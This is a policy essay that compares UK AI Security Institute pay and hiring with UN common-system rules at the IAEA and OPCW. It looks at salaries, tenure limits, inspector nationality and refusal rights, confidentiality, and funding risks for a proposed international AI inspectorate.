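|---|---|---|---|
| P-2 | $56,046 | About $30,400 | About $86,400 |
| P-3 | $71,335 | About $38,700 | About $110,000 |
| P-4 | $86,027 | About $46,600 | About $132,700 |
| P-5 | $103,165 | About $55,900 | About $159,100 |
| D-1 | $117,953 | About $63,900 | About $181,900 |

ICSC also lists a gross salary, which candidates can ignore. At the first step of P-5, it is $133,807. The organisation deducts an internal levy called "staff assessment", which at this grade is 17% on the first $50,000, 24% on the next $50,000 and 30% on the remainder. The levy totals $30,642, leaving the $103,165 in the table. IAEA's *Conditions of employment for professional staff* calls this net salary tax-free, and OPCW's *Working together for a world free of chemical weapons* describes its salaries as normally exempt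 from national income tax. The main exception is American citizens, who owe US tax on such income, though the organisation may reimburse them.

The local payment, called post adjustment, is a percentage of net base salary that ICSC sets for each place. *Post adjustment classification memo for April 2026* (Balde, 2026) lists 54.2% for Austria, 48.7% for the Netherlands and 79% for the United Kingdom. ICSC explained in a February 2026 circular that the payment is meant to give staff everywhere the same purchasing power as colleagues in New York. The percentages move with exchange rates, which keeps pay in Vienna or The Hague fairly steady in euros.

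A rise in the published scale therefore does not necessarily raise anyone's pay. The UN General Assembly increased the scale by 1.6% from January 2026, and ICSC cut the local percentages to offset this. *Impact on the post adjustment classification of duty stations* (Pagan, 2026) gives the example of a P-4 official in Paris whose base salary rose by $125 a month but whose take-home pay rose by only €7. UK AISI similarly reduced its researchers' allowances to offset civil service pay awards.

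The UN sets the level of the whole scale using the Noblemaire principle, which dates from the League of Nations and holds that international salaries should be high enough to attract citizens of the country with the best-paid national civil service. The UN treats the US federal service as the best-paid, and the General Assembly wants net pay in New York to be 10% to 20% higher than for comparable federal jobs in Washington. An inspectorate on this scale would therefore tie its salaries to US federal pay, regardless of what OpenAI or Anthropic offered.

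The gap between UN and American pay is also in dispute. In July 2026 ICSC decided to study the gap until July 2028 and meanwhile freeze net pay in New York, according to *ICSC agrees on the changes it will recommend to the General Assembly* (2026) by FICSA, a federation of staff associations. FICSA objected that a freeze during high inflation would damage morale. Because New York is the base of the UN pay system, the freeze would hold down purchasing power in Vienna and The Hague too.

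### A £145,000 British post against a job in Vienna

The closest match for a Level 7 researcher at UK AISI is probably a P-5, the grade at which the IAEA hires senior inspectors. IAEA's *Senior Inspector (P5)* notice offered the first-step salary of $103,165 and a post adjustment of $53,749, slightly less than the April 2026 rate would give. The comparison below rests on these assumptions:

- Both people are single, with no children or student loans, and the P-5 official is not American.
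- The British researcher pays income tax and National Insurance at the 2026–27 rates for England. She has no tax-free personal allowance, because her income is too high, and pays 7.35% of her £76,475 base salary into the civil service pension scheme.
- The P-5 official starts on the first step, receives the April 2026 post adjustment and pays 7.9% of her "pensionable remuneration" into the UN pension fund. This is a notional salary, well above the one she receives. An estimate from neighbouring points on the pension scale that ICSC introduced in February 2026 puts it at about $242,000.
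- One pound buys $1.33, the rate used for UK AISI's pay earlier.
- Health insurance, rent subsidies, school fees and relocation payments are left out.

| | UK AISI Level 7, London | P-5, Vienna | P-5, The Hague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | £145,000 | $103,165 | $103,165 |
| Post adjustment | None | $55,900 | $50,200 |
| Income tax | −£48,900 | None | None |
| National Insurance | −£4,900 | None | None |
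| Employee pension contribution | −£5,600 | −$19,100 | −$19,100 |
| Take-home pay | About £85,500 | About $140,000 (£105,000) | About $134,300 (£100,700) |
| Take-home pay with a dependent spouse | About £85,500 | About $149,500 (£112,100) | About $143,500 (£107,600) |

The official in Vienna takes home nearly £20,000 a year more than the British researcher, and the one in The Hague about £15,000 more. For the researcher to take home as much as the Vienna official, a London employer would have to pay her a salary of roughly £182,000, or the pound would have to rise to about $1.64. Health insurance would narrow the gap but probably not close it, since the IAEA deducts premiums from salary while the British researcher pays for the National Health Service through her taxes.

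The gap is wider for staff with a dependent spouse, because the common system adds 6% of salary and post adjustment and UK AISI pays no equivalent. Living costs widen it further, since ICSC's percentages imply that Britain is about 16% more expensive than Vienna for international staff, although a young researcher may spend somewhat differently from a UN official.

Pay would be competitive with UK AISI's even one grade lower. On the same assumptions, a first-step P-4 takes home about £87,700 a year in Vienna and £84,100 in The Hague. The Hague figure may be a little high, because OPCW's *Senior Internal Auditor (P-4)* notice of December 2025 estimated pay at $10,094 a month before pension contributions, or about £79,000 a year after them.

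Young researchers would find it hard to qualify for these grades. In August 2026 the OPCW asked for five years of relevant experience and an advanced degree for an inspector at P-3, or seven years with a first degree, and UN bodies usually ask for about ten years at P-5. Nitarshan Rajkumar, the only frontier AI researcher in the British department when the taskforce began, had three years of experience. Under similar requirements, someone like him would probably enter at P-2 and take home about £57,300 in Vienna. UK AISI could place him at any of its five levels, depending on the role and his experience. An inspectorate may lose more red-teamers in their twenties because of the experience required at each grade than because it lacks an AI allowance.

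### Adding a technical allowance

An inspectorate in the UN common system could not copy UK AISI's technical allowance, because the system sets pay by grade, step, duty station and family circumstances. Two P-5 officials in the same city earn much the same whether they test models or manage buildings. The International Civil Service Commission can recommend a change, but only the General Assembly can approve one for the whole system.

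The system has one narrow exception, an incentive the General Assembly approved in 2015 for recruiting experts in highly specialised fields when an organisation cannot otherwise attract them. It can be worth up to 25% of net base salary a year, or almost $26,000 at the first step of P-5. That maximum would raise take-home pay in Vienna to about £124,000, which a London company could match with a salary of around £218,000. An inspectorate could use this incentive without any change to the salary scale.

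Member states could also keep the inspectorate outside the common system and set its pay themselves. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund set their own salaries, partly by comparison with private employers in the United States. They can afford to because both earn income from lending, whereas an inspectorate would probably depend on contributions from its members.

Leaving the UN common system does not by itself raise specialists' pay. The European Commission has its own scales and still hired most of the AI Office's technical staff as contract agents on ordinary grades. It gave its lead scientific adviser a much higher grade instead of an allowance. An inspectorate could do the same within the UN scale by classing a few scientific posts as D-1, but that would mean grading scientists who manage nobody as directors.

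Independence would also have administrative costs. The inspectorate would need its own pay surveys and probably its own pension scheme, since the UN Joint Staff Pension Fund is for organisations that take part in the common system. The OPCW has moved towards the UN's arrangements. In 2023 its member states authorised it to conclude an agreement to join the fund (OPCW, 2024).

### Hiring without a competition

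The British institute appointed many of its specialists without the usual open competition, under class approvals from the Civil Service Commission. International bodies have good reason to avoid this, because member states watch closely who gets the jobs. But their founding treaties leave some room for it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, makes the "highest standards of efficiency, competence and integrity" the main consideration in employing staff and calls for recruiting them from a wide range of countries, but it does not require a competition.

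The obstacle is in the staff regulations, which are subordinate to the treaty. The UN's regulations require competitive selection "so far as practicable", and other bodies have similar rules. An inspectorate's member states could therefore allow something like a class approval without amending the treaty.

The delay that this would avoid is substantial. The table comes from OPCW's *Programme Performance for the Year 2024* (2025).

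| Year | Target time to hire | Actual time to hire |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 60 working days | 82 working days |
| 2023 | 60 working days | 73 working days |
| 2024 | 75 working days | 72 working days |

The OPCW met its target in 2024 because it had relaxed the target. Hiring was only one day faster than the year before, even though the number of completed recruitments fell from 59 to 46. Seventy-two working days is more than 14 weeks, compared with the one week that UK AISI's candidates reportedly expected. The OPCW does not define when the count starts or stops, so it may exclude a new inspector's notice period and move to The Hague. The IAEA does not seem to publish an equally simple figure.

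Both organisations already limit competition in some cases. A vacancy list from the IAEA (2025) marked a six-month food chemistry consultancy as not fully competitive and a 36-month safeguards analyst post as fully competitive. The consultancy was still open to applicants, but for only two weeks. An inspectorate could use such contracts to get help designing its checks from someone who had trained a large model. It could not easily send a consultant to inspect a data centre, because states normally expect to know and accept the inspectors who enter their facilities.

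The OPCW opens some inspector posts only to people who have held the job before, much as the British rules let departments bring back former civil servants. This saves training but leaves very few candidates. In August 2026 it was advertising one of these posts, *Inspector (Advanced Health and Safety Specialist) (P-3) Rehire (Re-advertised)*, for a second time, which suggests that the first round did not fill it. Applicants had to be former inspectors and registered paramedics with recent clinical experience. An AI inspectorate that looked only for people who had both trained frontier models and inspected a company would find even fewer candidates.

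No international organisation appears to have published anything quite like UK AISI's class approval. The European Commission, which is outside the common system, borrows national experts, and this is a partial parallel.

### Short terms and the seven-year limit

International staff rules allow short fixed terms. The IAEA's senior inspector post was for three years, and the OPCW's inspector post was for two, including six months' probation. A researcher who wanted to spend two years as an inspector before returning to a lab could do so at the OPCW without special permission. The EU AI Office's contract agents start on even shorter terms.

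The UN pension suits such tours badly. Staff who leave the fund with less than five years of contributions generally get back their own contributions with interest, but not their employer's. The employer contributes twice as much as the employee, about $38,000 a year for a first-step P-5, so a researcher on a two-year tour would lose a large part of her package. Paying her a modest sum in place of the pension would be fairer, though ICSC and the General Assembly would have to agree if the inspectorate belonged to the common system.

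The OPCW describes itself as a "non-career organisation" and limits professional staff to seven years in total, with few exceptions. The limit gives more countries a turn at supplying staff and brings in people with recent knowledge, but it also forces out experienced inspectors who are doing well and want to stay. OPCW (2023) acknowledged that the policy might reduce the secretariat's ability to carry out its mandate.

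Member states discussed modest exceptions to the tenure policy between 2020 and 2022, and again in autumn 2023. *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (Gordon and Ward Neiman, 2023), by the two ambassadors who led the later talks, found that the vast majority of delegations supported small changes. But some feared that rehiring former staff would further disadvantage under-represented regions, so the states agreed only on extensions. The director-general could keep up to ten people beyond seven years, for one year at a time and at most three times.

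In March 2025, the OPCW expanded rehiring by letting its director-general open some posts to former staff, normally after a break of three years (OPCW, 2025). A person can return once, for up to seven more years, and no more than 20 rehired staff can hold such posts at any time. The director-general must report each year on the effects, and the Executive Council will review the policy in 2027. Former inspectors already had a separate route back, which the member states had agreed to review in late 2024 (OPCW, 2024). They can now return under that route for at most three years, and their duties include coaching newer colleagues.

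A seven-year limit would do little harm to an AI inspectorate's short tours. If it had 100 specialists and all stayed the full seven years, it would need to replace about 14 a year, compared with 50 if everyone left after two. The limit would do more harm in posts that depend on long experience, such as maintaining the testing software or knowing a decade of one company's records. An average stay of six years would suit these posts, but it is hardly possible under the limit unless nearly everyone stays to the end.

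In mid-2024 the OPCW paused work on a new version of its system for analysing verification data because it was short of staff. By the end of the year the project was 60% complete, against a target of 90%. The OPCW does not attribute the shortage to the service limit, but the limit cannot have helped. The OPCW already exempts its language staff from the limit, as Gordon and Ward Neiman noted, so an inspectorate could reasonably exempt the engineers who maintain its tools.

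### Whether inspectors should get exceptional pay

Exceptional pay is worth more to staff when it is exempt from tax. If an inspectorate paid a P-5 official in Vienna an extra $100,000 a year, she would take home about £180,000, and a London company would have to offer a salary of roughly £323,000 to match it. Twenty such payments would cost $2 million a year, or just over 2% of what the OPCW spent in 2024, and would let the inspectorate compete for some of the engineers deterred by UK AISI's pay.

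An inspectorate that checked training records would also need those engineers more than UK AISI does. One missed violation could do far more damage than the extra salaries would cost.

The strongest objection to exceptional pay is the institutes' own hiring record. UK AISI recruited over 100 technical staff below market rates, and an ordinary P-5 in Vienna already takes home more than its Level 7 researchers. This suggests an inspectorate could fill most of its posts on the standard scale. The comparison is somewhat too favourable to the inspectorate, because UK AISI could also offer London, publications and early access to new models, while an inspector in Vienna might spend months on confidential records that she could never write about. Even so, the British record makes it hard to justify exceptional pay for every AI post.

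Colleagues would notice the difference in pay. An inspector who checked chips for tampering could hold the same grade and travel as much as the AI specialist working beside her, yet earn $100,000 less. International staff already have complaints about pay, as the reaction to the New York freeze showed. In the OPCW's 2023 survey, its staff engagement score was 60%, six points below the benchmark for government employers. That score has many possible causes, but it gives little reason to expect that staff would readily accept such a pay gap.

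The states that fund the inspectorate would object too, and at present they are reluctant to spend more. The OPCW described its finances before 2024 as "precarious", after inflation had eroded its budget for more than a decade. Staff cuts across the UN system in 2025 saved more than $1 billion, according to FICSA. A government that had just voted for those cuts would find it awkward to approve salaries well above those of its own senior scientists, particularly if most of the money went to nationals of a few rich countries.

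These objections apply more to a general AI allowance than to a small number of exceptional salaries. The OPCW's member states accepted exceptions to the seven-year rule once these had a fixed number of posts, annual reports and a review date. An inspectorate could ask for exceptional pay on the same terms, for perhaps 20 posts that require experience of large training runs. For all other posts it should require fewer years of experience, which would cost little and let a gifted 28-year-old start at P-4.

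## Nationality, access and independence in a body run by many states

UK AISI chooses its own testers, and no foreign government can veto them. An international inspectorate must recruit from many countries, let states refuse particular inspectors, keep its staff from taking instructions from their own governments, and protect the secrets of the companies it inspects. It could pay a researcher well and appoint her quickly, yet be unable to send her to the lab she knows best because the lab's home country had refused her. The IAEA and the OPCW already work under such rules. These rules would cause more trouble in AI, because the people with the right experience come from so few companies and countries.

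### Recruiting from many countries

The IAEA's Statute puts competence first in hiring. Subject to that, the director general must pay due regard to what each member contributes to the agency and to recruiting "on as wide a geographical basis as possible". Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention has much the same wording on geography but does not mention contributions. Neither text sets a quota, so a director could appoint three Americans in a row if they were the best candidates, but would have to defend the choice to governments whose citizens were not chosen.

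Article VIII also allows only citizens of member states to join the OPCW's staff. Unlike the American centre's citizenship rule, this one could exclude Americans. In September 2026 President Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. If the United States stayed out of an AI treaty that copied the OPCW's rule, the inspectorate could not employ any Americans, even those who had left OpenAI to join it. The treaty could avoid this by letting the director hire citizens of non-members for technical posts.

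Most of the companies that train the largest models are American, and most of the rest are Chinese. Britain has no major AI developer of its own, as The Indian Express noted, although Google DeepMind employs many researchers in London. Nobody seems to have counted the engineers at these companies by nationality. A count would be useful because the rules depend on a person's nationality rather than their employer. A Canadian who trained models at OpenAI has the same experience as her American colleagues, but an inspectorate could send her to more places, so people like her are probably the best recruits.

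The director could also balance nationalities across the whole staff instead of within each speciality. If 20 of 100 posts required experience of large training runs, the inspectorate could fill those 20 on skill alone and look for a wide spread of nationalities in the other 80. Many more countries have people who can check chips for tampering, audit a regulator or attack a model in their own language.

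### A state's right to refuse an inspector

Both organisations must tell a state whom they propose to send, and the state can refuse. The next table compares the IAEA's model safeguards agreement with the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

| | IAEA model agreement | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer | 30 days | 30 days after acknowledging the list |
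| If the state says nothing | The agency still needs its acceptance | The inspector counts as accepted |
| Objection to an accepted inspector | The agency withdraws the inspector at the state's request | Takes effect after 30 days |
| Objection after notice of an inspection | No special limit | The state cannot remove anyone named for that inspection |
| Refusals that obstruct the work | The director general can refer them to the Board of Governors | The director-general must refer them to the Executive Council |

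A state does not have to tell the OPCW why it refuses an inspector, so it can hide an objection to the person's nationality, former employer or skill.

In September 2023, Iran used its right of refusal to withdraw its acceptance of several IAEA inspectors, about a third of the core group of the most experienced inspectors assigned to the country. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said these inspectors had "unique knowledge in enrichment technology". He condemned the decision but conceded that the agreement formally permitted it.

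Iran appears to have chosen which inspectors to bar by nationality. A diplomat in Vienna said that Iran had removed all the French and German inspectors and that the team already had no American or British ones, according to Dawn's *IAEA condemns Iran’s barring of inspectors* (2023). Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023) reported that Iran's foreign ministry called the move retaliation for "political abuses" by those four countries. Iran did not need to show wrongdoing by any inspector. The agency's enrichment expertise came largely from a few countries, so a quarrel with those countries was enough to remove much of it. Two months later Grossi was still calling the barring a "very serious blow" to the agency's work, according to Reuters' *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow to IAEA's work, Grossi says* (2023).

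AI expertise is likely to be at least as concentrated. Suppose an inspectorate has 20 people who have worked on large training runs: ten Americans, four Chinese, two Britons and four from elsewhere. The table shows how many of them it could send in different circumstances. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can request a challenge inspection, and nobody from either country may join the inspection team.

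| Inspection | Specialists available |
|---|---|
| Routine, in the United States, with no refusals | 20 |
| Routine, in the United States, which refuses the Chinese | 16 |
| Routine, in China, which refuses the Americans | 10 |
| Challenge, in China, at American request | 6 |
| The same, but China also refuses the Britons | 4 |

The numbers are invented, but any similar mix of nationalities would leave the inspectorate with the fewest experts for the most important inspections. Four people could not carry out two inspections in the same month and also cover for illness and leave.

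An AI treaty should therefore follow the chemical weapons rules more closely than the nuclear ones. Counting silence as consent prevents a state from blocking inspectors by not replying, and barring refusals after notice of an inspection prevents last-minute removals. The treaty could also limit how many inspectors a state may refuse. The limit should apply to each speciality, for example a tenth of those who have worked on large training runs, because a limit on the whole list could still let a state remove most of the experts it feared. But some states might join only if they could refuse any inspector, and a weaker right to inspect in China or the United States would be better than a strong one that applied in neither.

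### Instructions and secrets

Officials at a national institute work for their government. Jade Leung advised the British prime minister while she was UK AISI's chief technology officer, which helped make the institute attractive to recruits. An international inspector could not advise a government this way. Under the OPCW's *Staff Regulations and Interim Staff Rules*, staff may neither seek nor accept instructions from any government, and must promptly tell the director-general if a government presses them to break their duty of loyalty. Member states also promise not to try to influence them.

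The same rules bar staff from accepting pay from a government or any other outside source, unless the director-general approves an exception. This would rule out much of the staff borrowing that national institutes rely on. The American centre can take on a professor still paid by her university, and the EU AI Office can take on an expert still paid by her ministry. An inspector paid by her ministry would depend on her home government for her salary and her next job while she judged whether that government had kept an agreement. Borrowed staff could still help to build testing software, but they should not sign inspection reports.

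Staff must also keep confidential what they learn about the companies they inspect. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires each of them to sign a secrecy agreement that lasts for five years after they leave. The OPCW's staff regulations set no time limit on secrecy and forbid former staff to use what they learned for private advantage. Inspectors need written approval to publish anything based on what they learned. This would be a considerable loss for a researcher used to publishing at UK AISI.

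Companies would still have reason to worry. An inspector who had seen how Anthropic chose its training data could join OpenAI and make better choices there without telling a colleague anything, and it would be hard to prove that she had broken her agreement. A company worried about this would ask its government to refuse inspectors who seemed likely to move to a rival, and the government could agree without explaining why.

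The chemical weapons rules also let a state protect secrets during a challenge inspection. It may cover sensitive equipment, log off computer systems and turn off devices that display data. These measures are reasonable in a chemical plant, where inspectors can still take samples, but in a data centre they could hide almost everything the inspectors had come to check. The state must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered is not being used to break the rules, but this is hard to show for a training run while the computers are logged off.

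A more useful precedent is the IAEA's model agreement, which lets a state ask the agency to examine especially sensitive design information on the state's own premises, so that the documents never leave. An AI inspectorate could likewise run its checks on the company's computers and take away only the result. It would then need people who could verify that a check was genuine even though the company being inspected had supplied the machine. Few red-teamers or auditors could do that, so stronger secrecy would make the inspectorate even more dependent on people from the labs.

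### The dispute over British access

British testers had trouble getting access to American models in September 2026, even though Britain is one of America's closest allies. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from every organisation outside the United States, and Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back other new models until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the request had been made.

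The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". Britain had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either American testers had seen that model first or officials had not applied the policy consistently.

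The restriction was brief. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The White House did not immediately comment, but Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that month that UK AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

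The dispute is limited evidence about an inspectorate, because it lasted only a few weeks and concerned voluntary testing. A treaty would give inspectors a legal right of access, which a government could not withdraw by telephoning two companies. But the American reason for the delay was sensible, and it would apply more strongly to an inspectorate. If a model can find flaws in American networks, the United States will want to repair them before an inspector from a rival country sees what the model can do. The treaty could allow a fixed period for such repairs, perhaps 30 days, so that a state could not use them to keep inspectors out indefinitely. It could also forbid the company to release the model until the inspectors had finished.

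Business Standard reports that the American government had earlier blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, a restriction that would be harder to accommodate. If a similar order applied during a challenge inspection of an American lab, nobody could inspect the model, because the treaty would exclude Americans from the team and the order would deny everyone else access. The treaty would have to explicitly exempt inspectors from such orders.

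### A former employee as lead inspector

An American engineer who helped train the largest models at a frontier lab in San Francisco might leave and, six months later, be working for an inspectorate that uses the OPCW's rules. Her director might want her to lead an inspection of her old lab because nobody else knows its records so well.

She cannot join or lead the team for a challenge inspection because she is a national of the inspected state. No such rule applies to a routine inspection, so the director has to decide.

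The first problem is her shares. The OPCW's rules require staff to disclose a financial interest in any company they deal with, but holding shares counts as an interest only if it gives substantial control. That rule might be adequate for a chemist with a few shares in a large manufacturer. But at the $900 billion valuation that Anthropic was approaching in May 2026, a thousandth of one per cent of the company would be worth $9 million and give her no control. The inspectorate would need a stricter rule, closer to the one under which Ian Hogarth sold his AI investments. The director should make her sell before she inspects any lab, not just her old one, because a damning report on a competitor could also raise the value of her shares. If she cannot sell shares in a private company quickly, she should work on the inspectorate's software until she can.

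Selling the shares would not remove her loyalty to former colleagues or her interest in defending her own work. The OPCW's rules on staff duties set no waiting period, so the inspectorate would have to choose one. After two years she would look independent, but she would know much less about the lab's current methods, and a two-year tour would be over. One year is a reasonable compromise, and she could inspect other labs in the meantime. She should never inspect a training run that she worked on, because she would be checking her own records.

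Clearance is easier. The convention requires the OPCW to notify a state at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see confidential information about that state. For an inspector, the notice proposing her appointment meets this requirement. The United States might prefer her to hold an American security clearance as well, and as a citizen she could probably get one more easily than her colleagues. The director should refuse to make this a condition, because a government that can revoke an inspector's clearance can end her inspection, and she would know that while writing her report.

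The United States would then have 30 days to object. The removal of Collin Burns from the American centre, reportedly because he had worked for Anthropic, suggests that the government could care more about her former employer than her American citizenship. Her old lab might also lobby against her because she knew where to look. The director should propose several people with similar skills at the same time, so that a refusal would not stop the inspection. If the government accepted her and later changed its mind, its objection would take effect after 30 days and could not remove her from an inspection the government already knew about.

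Only the countries where an inspection takes place can refuse an inspector, but other states read the report. If an American inspector found nothing wrong at a lab where she used to work, China could reasonably wonder whether she had looked hard enough, and it might then demand a Chinese lead inspector for Chinese labs. If she found a violation, the lab could call her a disgruntled former employee. Either complaint could make her report useless, even if it was unfair.

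The director should therefore choose somebody else to lead. A lead inspector needs judgement, authority and enough technical knowledge to follow an argument, and a Canadian or Brazilian with experience at another lab could have all three. Once the American has waited a year and sold her shares, she could join the team as a specialist on runs she had not worked on, with a colleague of another nationality checking her conclusions. Before then, she could teach the team to recognise genuine training records without using her old lab's secrets. The inspection would be somewhat slower and might miss something she would have noticed at once, but other governments would be much more likely to believe the result.

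### Many funders and many governments

The trouble at the American centre came from a single government that changed its mind. An inspectorate with many members would depend less on one election, but those members would control it together. The rule against instructions stops a government from directing the staff on its own, but the IAEA's director general works under the authority of a board of member states. In an interview with Gevorgyan (2026), in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, Tariq Rauf likewise notes that the members both fund the agency and instruct its head.

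This gave little protection to the OPCW's first director-general, José Bustani of Brazil. The convention gives a director-general a four-year term, but the member states removed Bustani in April 2002, about a year into his second, officially because they lacked confidence in him. According to the encyclopedia article *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, the Guardian columnist George Monbiot argued that the United States had forced Bustani out and had earlier tried to persuade Brazil to recall him. Monbiot has strong views, but the United States did openly lead the campaign against Bustani, and accused him of mismanagement.

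Forty-eight states voted to remove him, seven voted against and 43 abstained. The convention requires two-thirds of the members present and voting, so abstentions did not count, and the votes of fewer than half the states in the room were enough. An international labour tribunal ruled in 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not return to the job. He could lose his post without the other members agreeing with the United States, as long as most of them avoided a quarrel with it.

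The removal was still slower and more public than that of Burns, who lost his job within days and without a vote. An AI treaty could protect the director better by making dismissal depend on the votes of two-thirds of all members, so that an abstention would count in the director's favour. It could also allow dismissal only after an independent panel has found misconduct.

Funding would remain a weakness. OPCW members share its costs on the United Nations scale, under which the United States pays 22% and China about 20%. If an AI inspectorate used the same scale, the two countries with the most to inspect would provide roughly 42% of its budget. If that budget matched UK AISI's $88 million a year, the United States could withhold about $19 million a year. Under the OPCW's rules, the United States would lose its vote only when it owed two full years' contributions, or nearly $39 million.

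Losing 22% of its budget would hurt the inspectorate, but it would still be less exposed than the American centre, which gets all its money from one government. The inspectorate could reduce the risk by holding a reserve that covered its largest contributor's share for two years. Governments that had just cut the UN's budget might be reluctant to pay for a reserve, though it would cost less than replacing researchers who left because they feared for their jobs.

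On balance, having many funders would protect an inspectorate's existence better than it would protect individual staff. No single government could close it or halt its hiring as easily as the White House could at the American centre. But a researcher considering a job there would have to ask which of several governments might object to her, and that could change while she worked there.

### Recruiting without a national mission

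The mission that helped UK AISI recruit was partly national, since ministers wanted Britain to lead in AI safety. An international inspectorate could not ask recruits to serve their country. OPCW staff swear to act "with the interests of the Organisation only in view", though under the rules they are not expected to give up their national sentiments.

Geoffrey Irving said he joined UK AISI because he worried about slow safety research and poor coordination. Those worries have little to do with Britain and apply at least as well to an international body. UK AISI can also hire people of almost any nationality, and foreigners presumably join for reasons other than loyalty to Britain. An inspectorate should therefore also be able to recruit by appealing to people's wish to prevent a disaster, at least among those who already worry about that risk.

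The practical attractions would be weaker. Irving liked doing technical work close to people who made policy, but an inspector would report facts and leave the decisions to a board. An inspector could also publish little and could not advise her own government. The inspectorate might attract fewer people who want to do research, since checking records at a data centre is more like auditing than science.

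A patriotic researcher might avoid the job. If an American inspector reported a violation by an American lab, some politicians at home would call her disloyal, and other labs might hesitate to hire her. A Chinese inspector could face worse. The treaty forbids governments from influencing serving staff, but it cannot make a company offer a former inspector a job. The risk would be easier to accept if the inspectorate gave some staff permanent posts and helped others find work in a third country.

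If the United States and China both joined, the inspectorate could offer researchers the chance to examine the leading labs in both countries, which no national institute can match. Someone who left a lab because she feared a race between the two countries could help each check what the other was doing, provided both let her in. This might appeal to the people an inspectorate needs.
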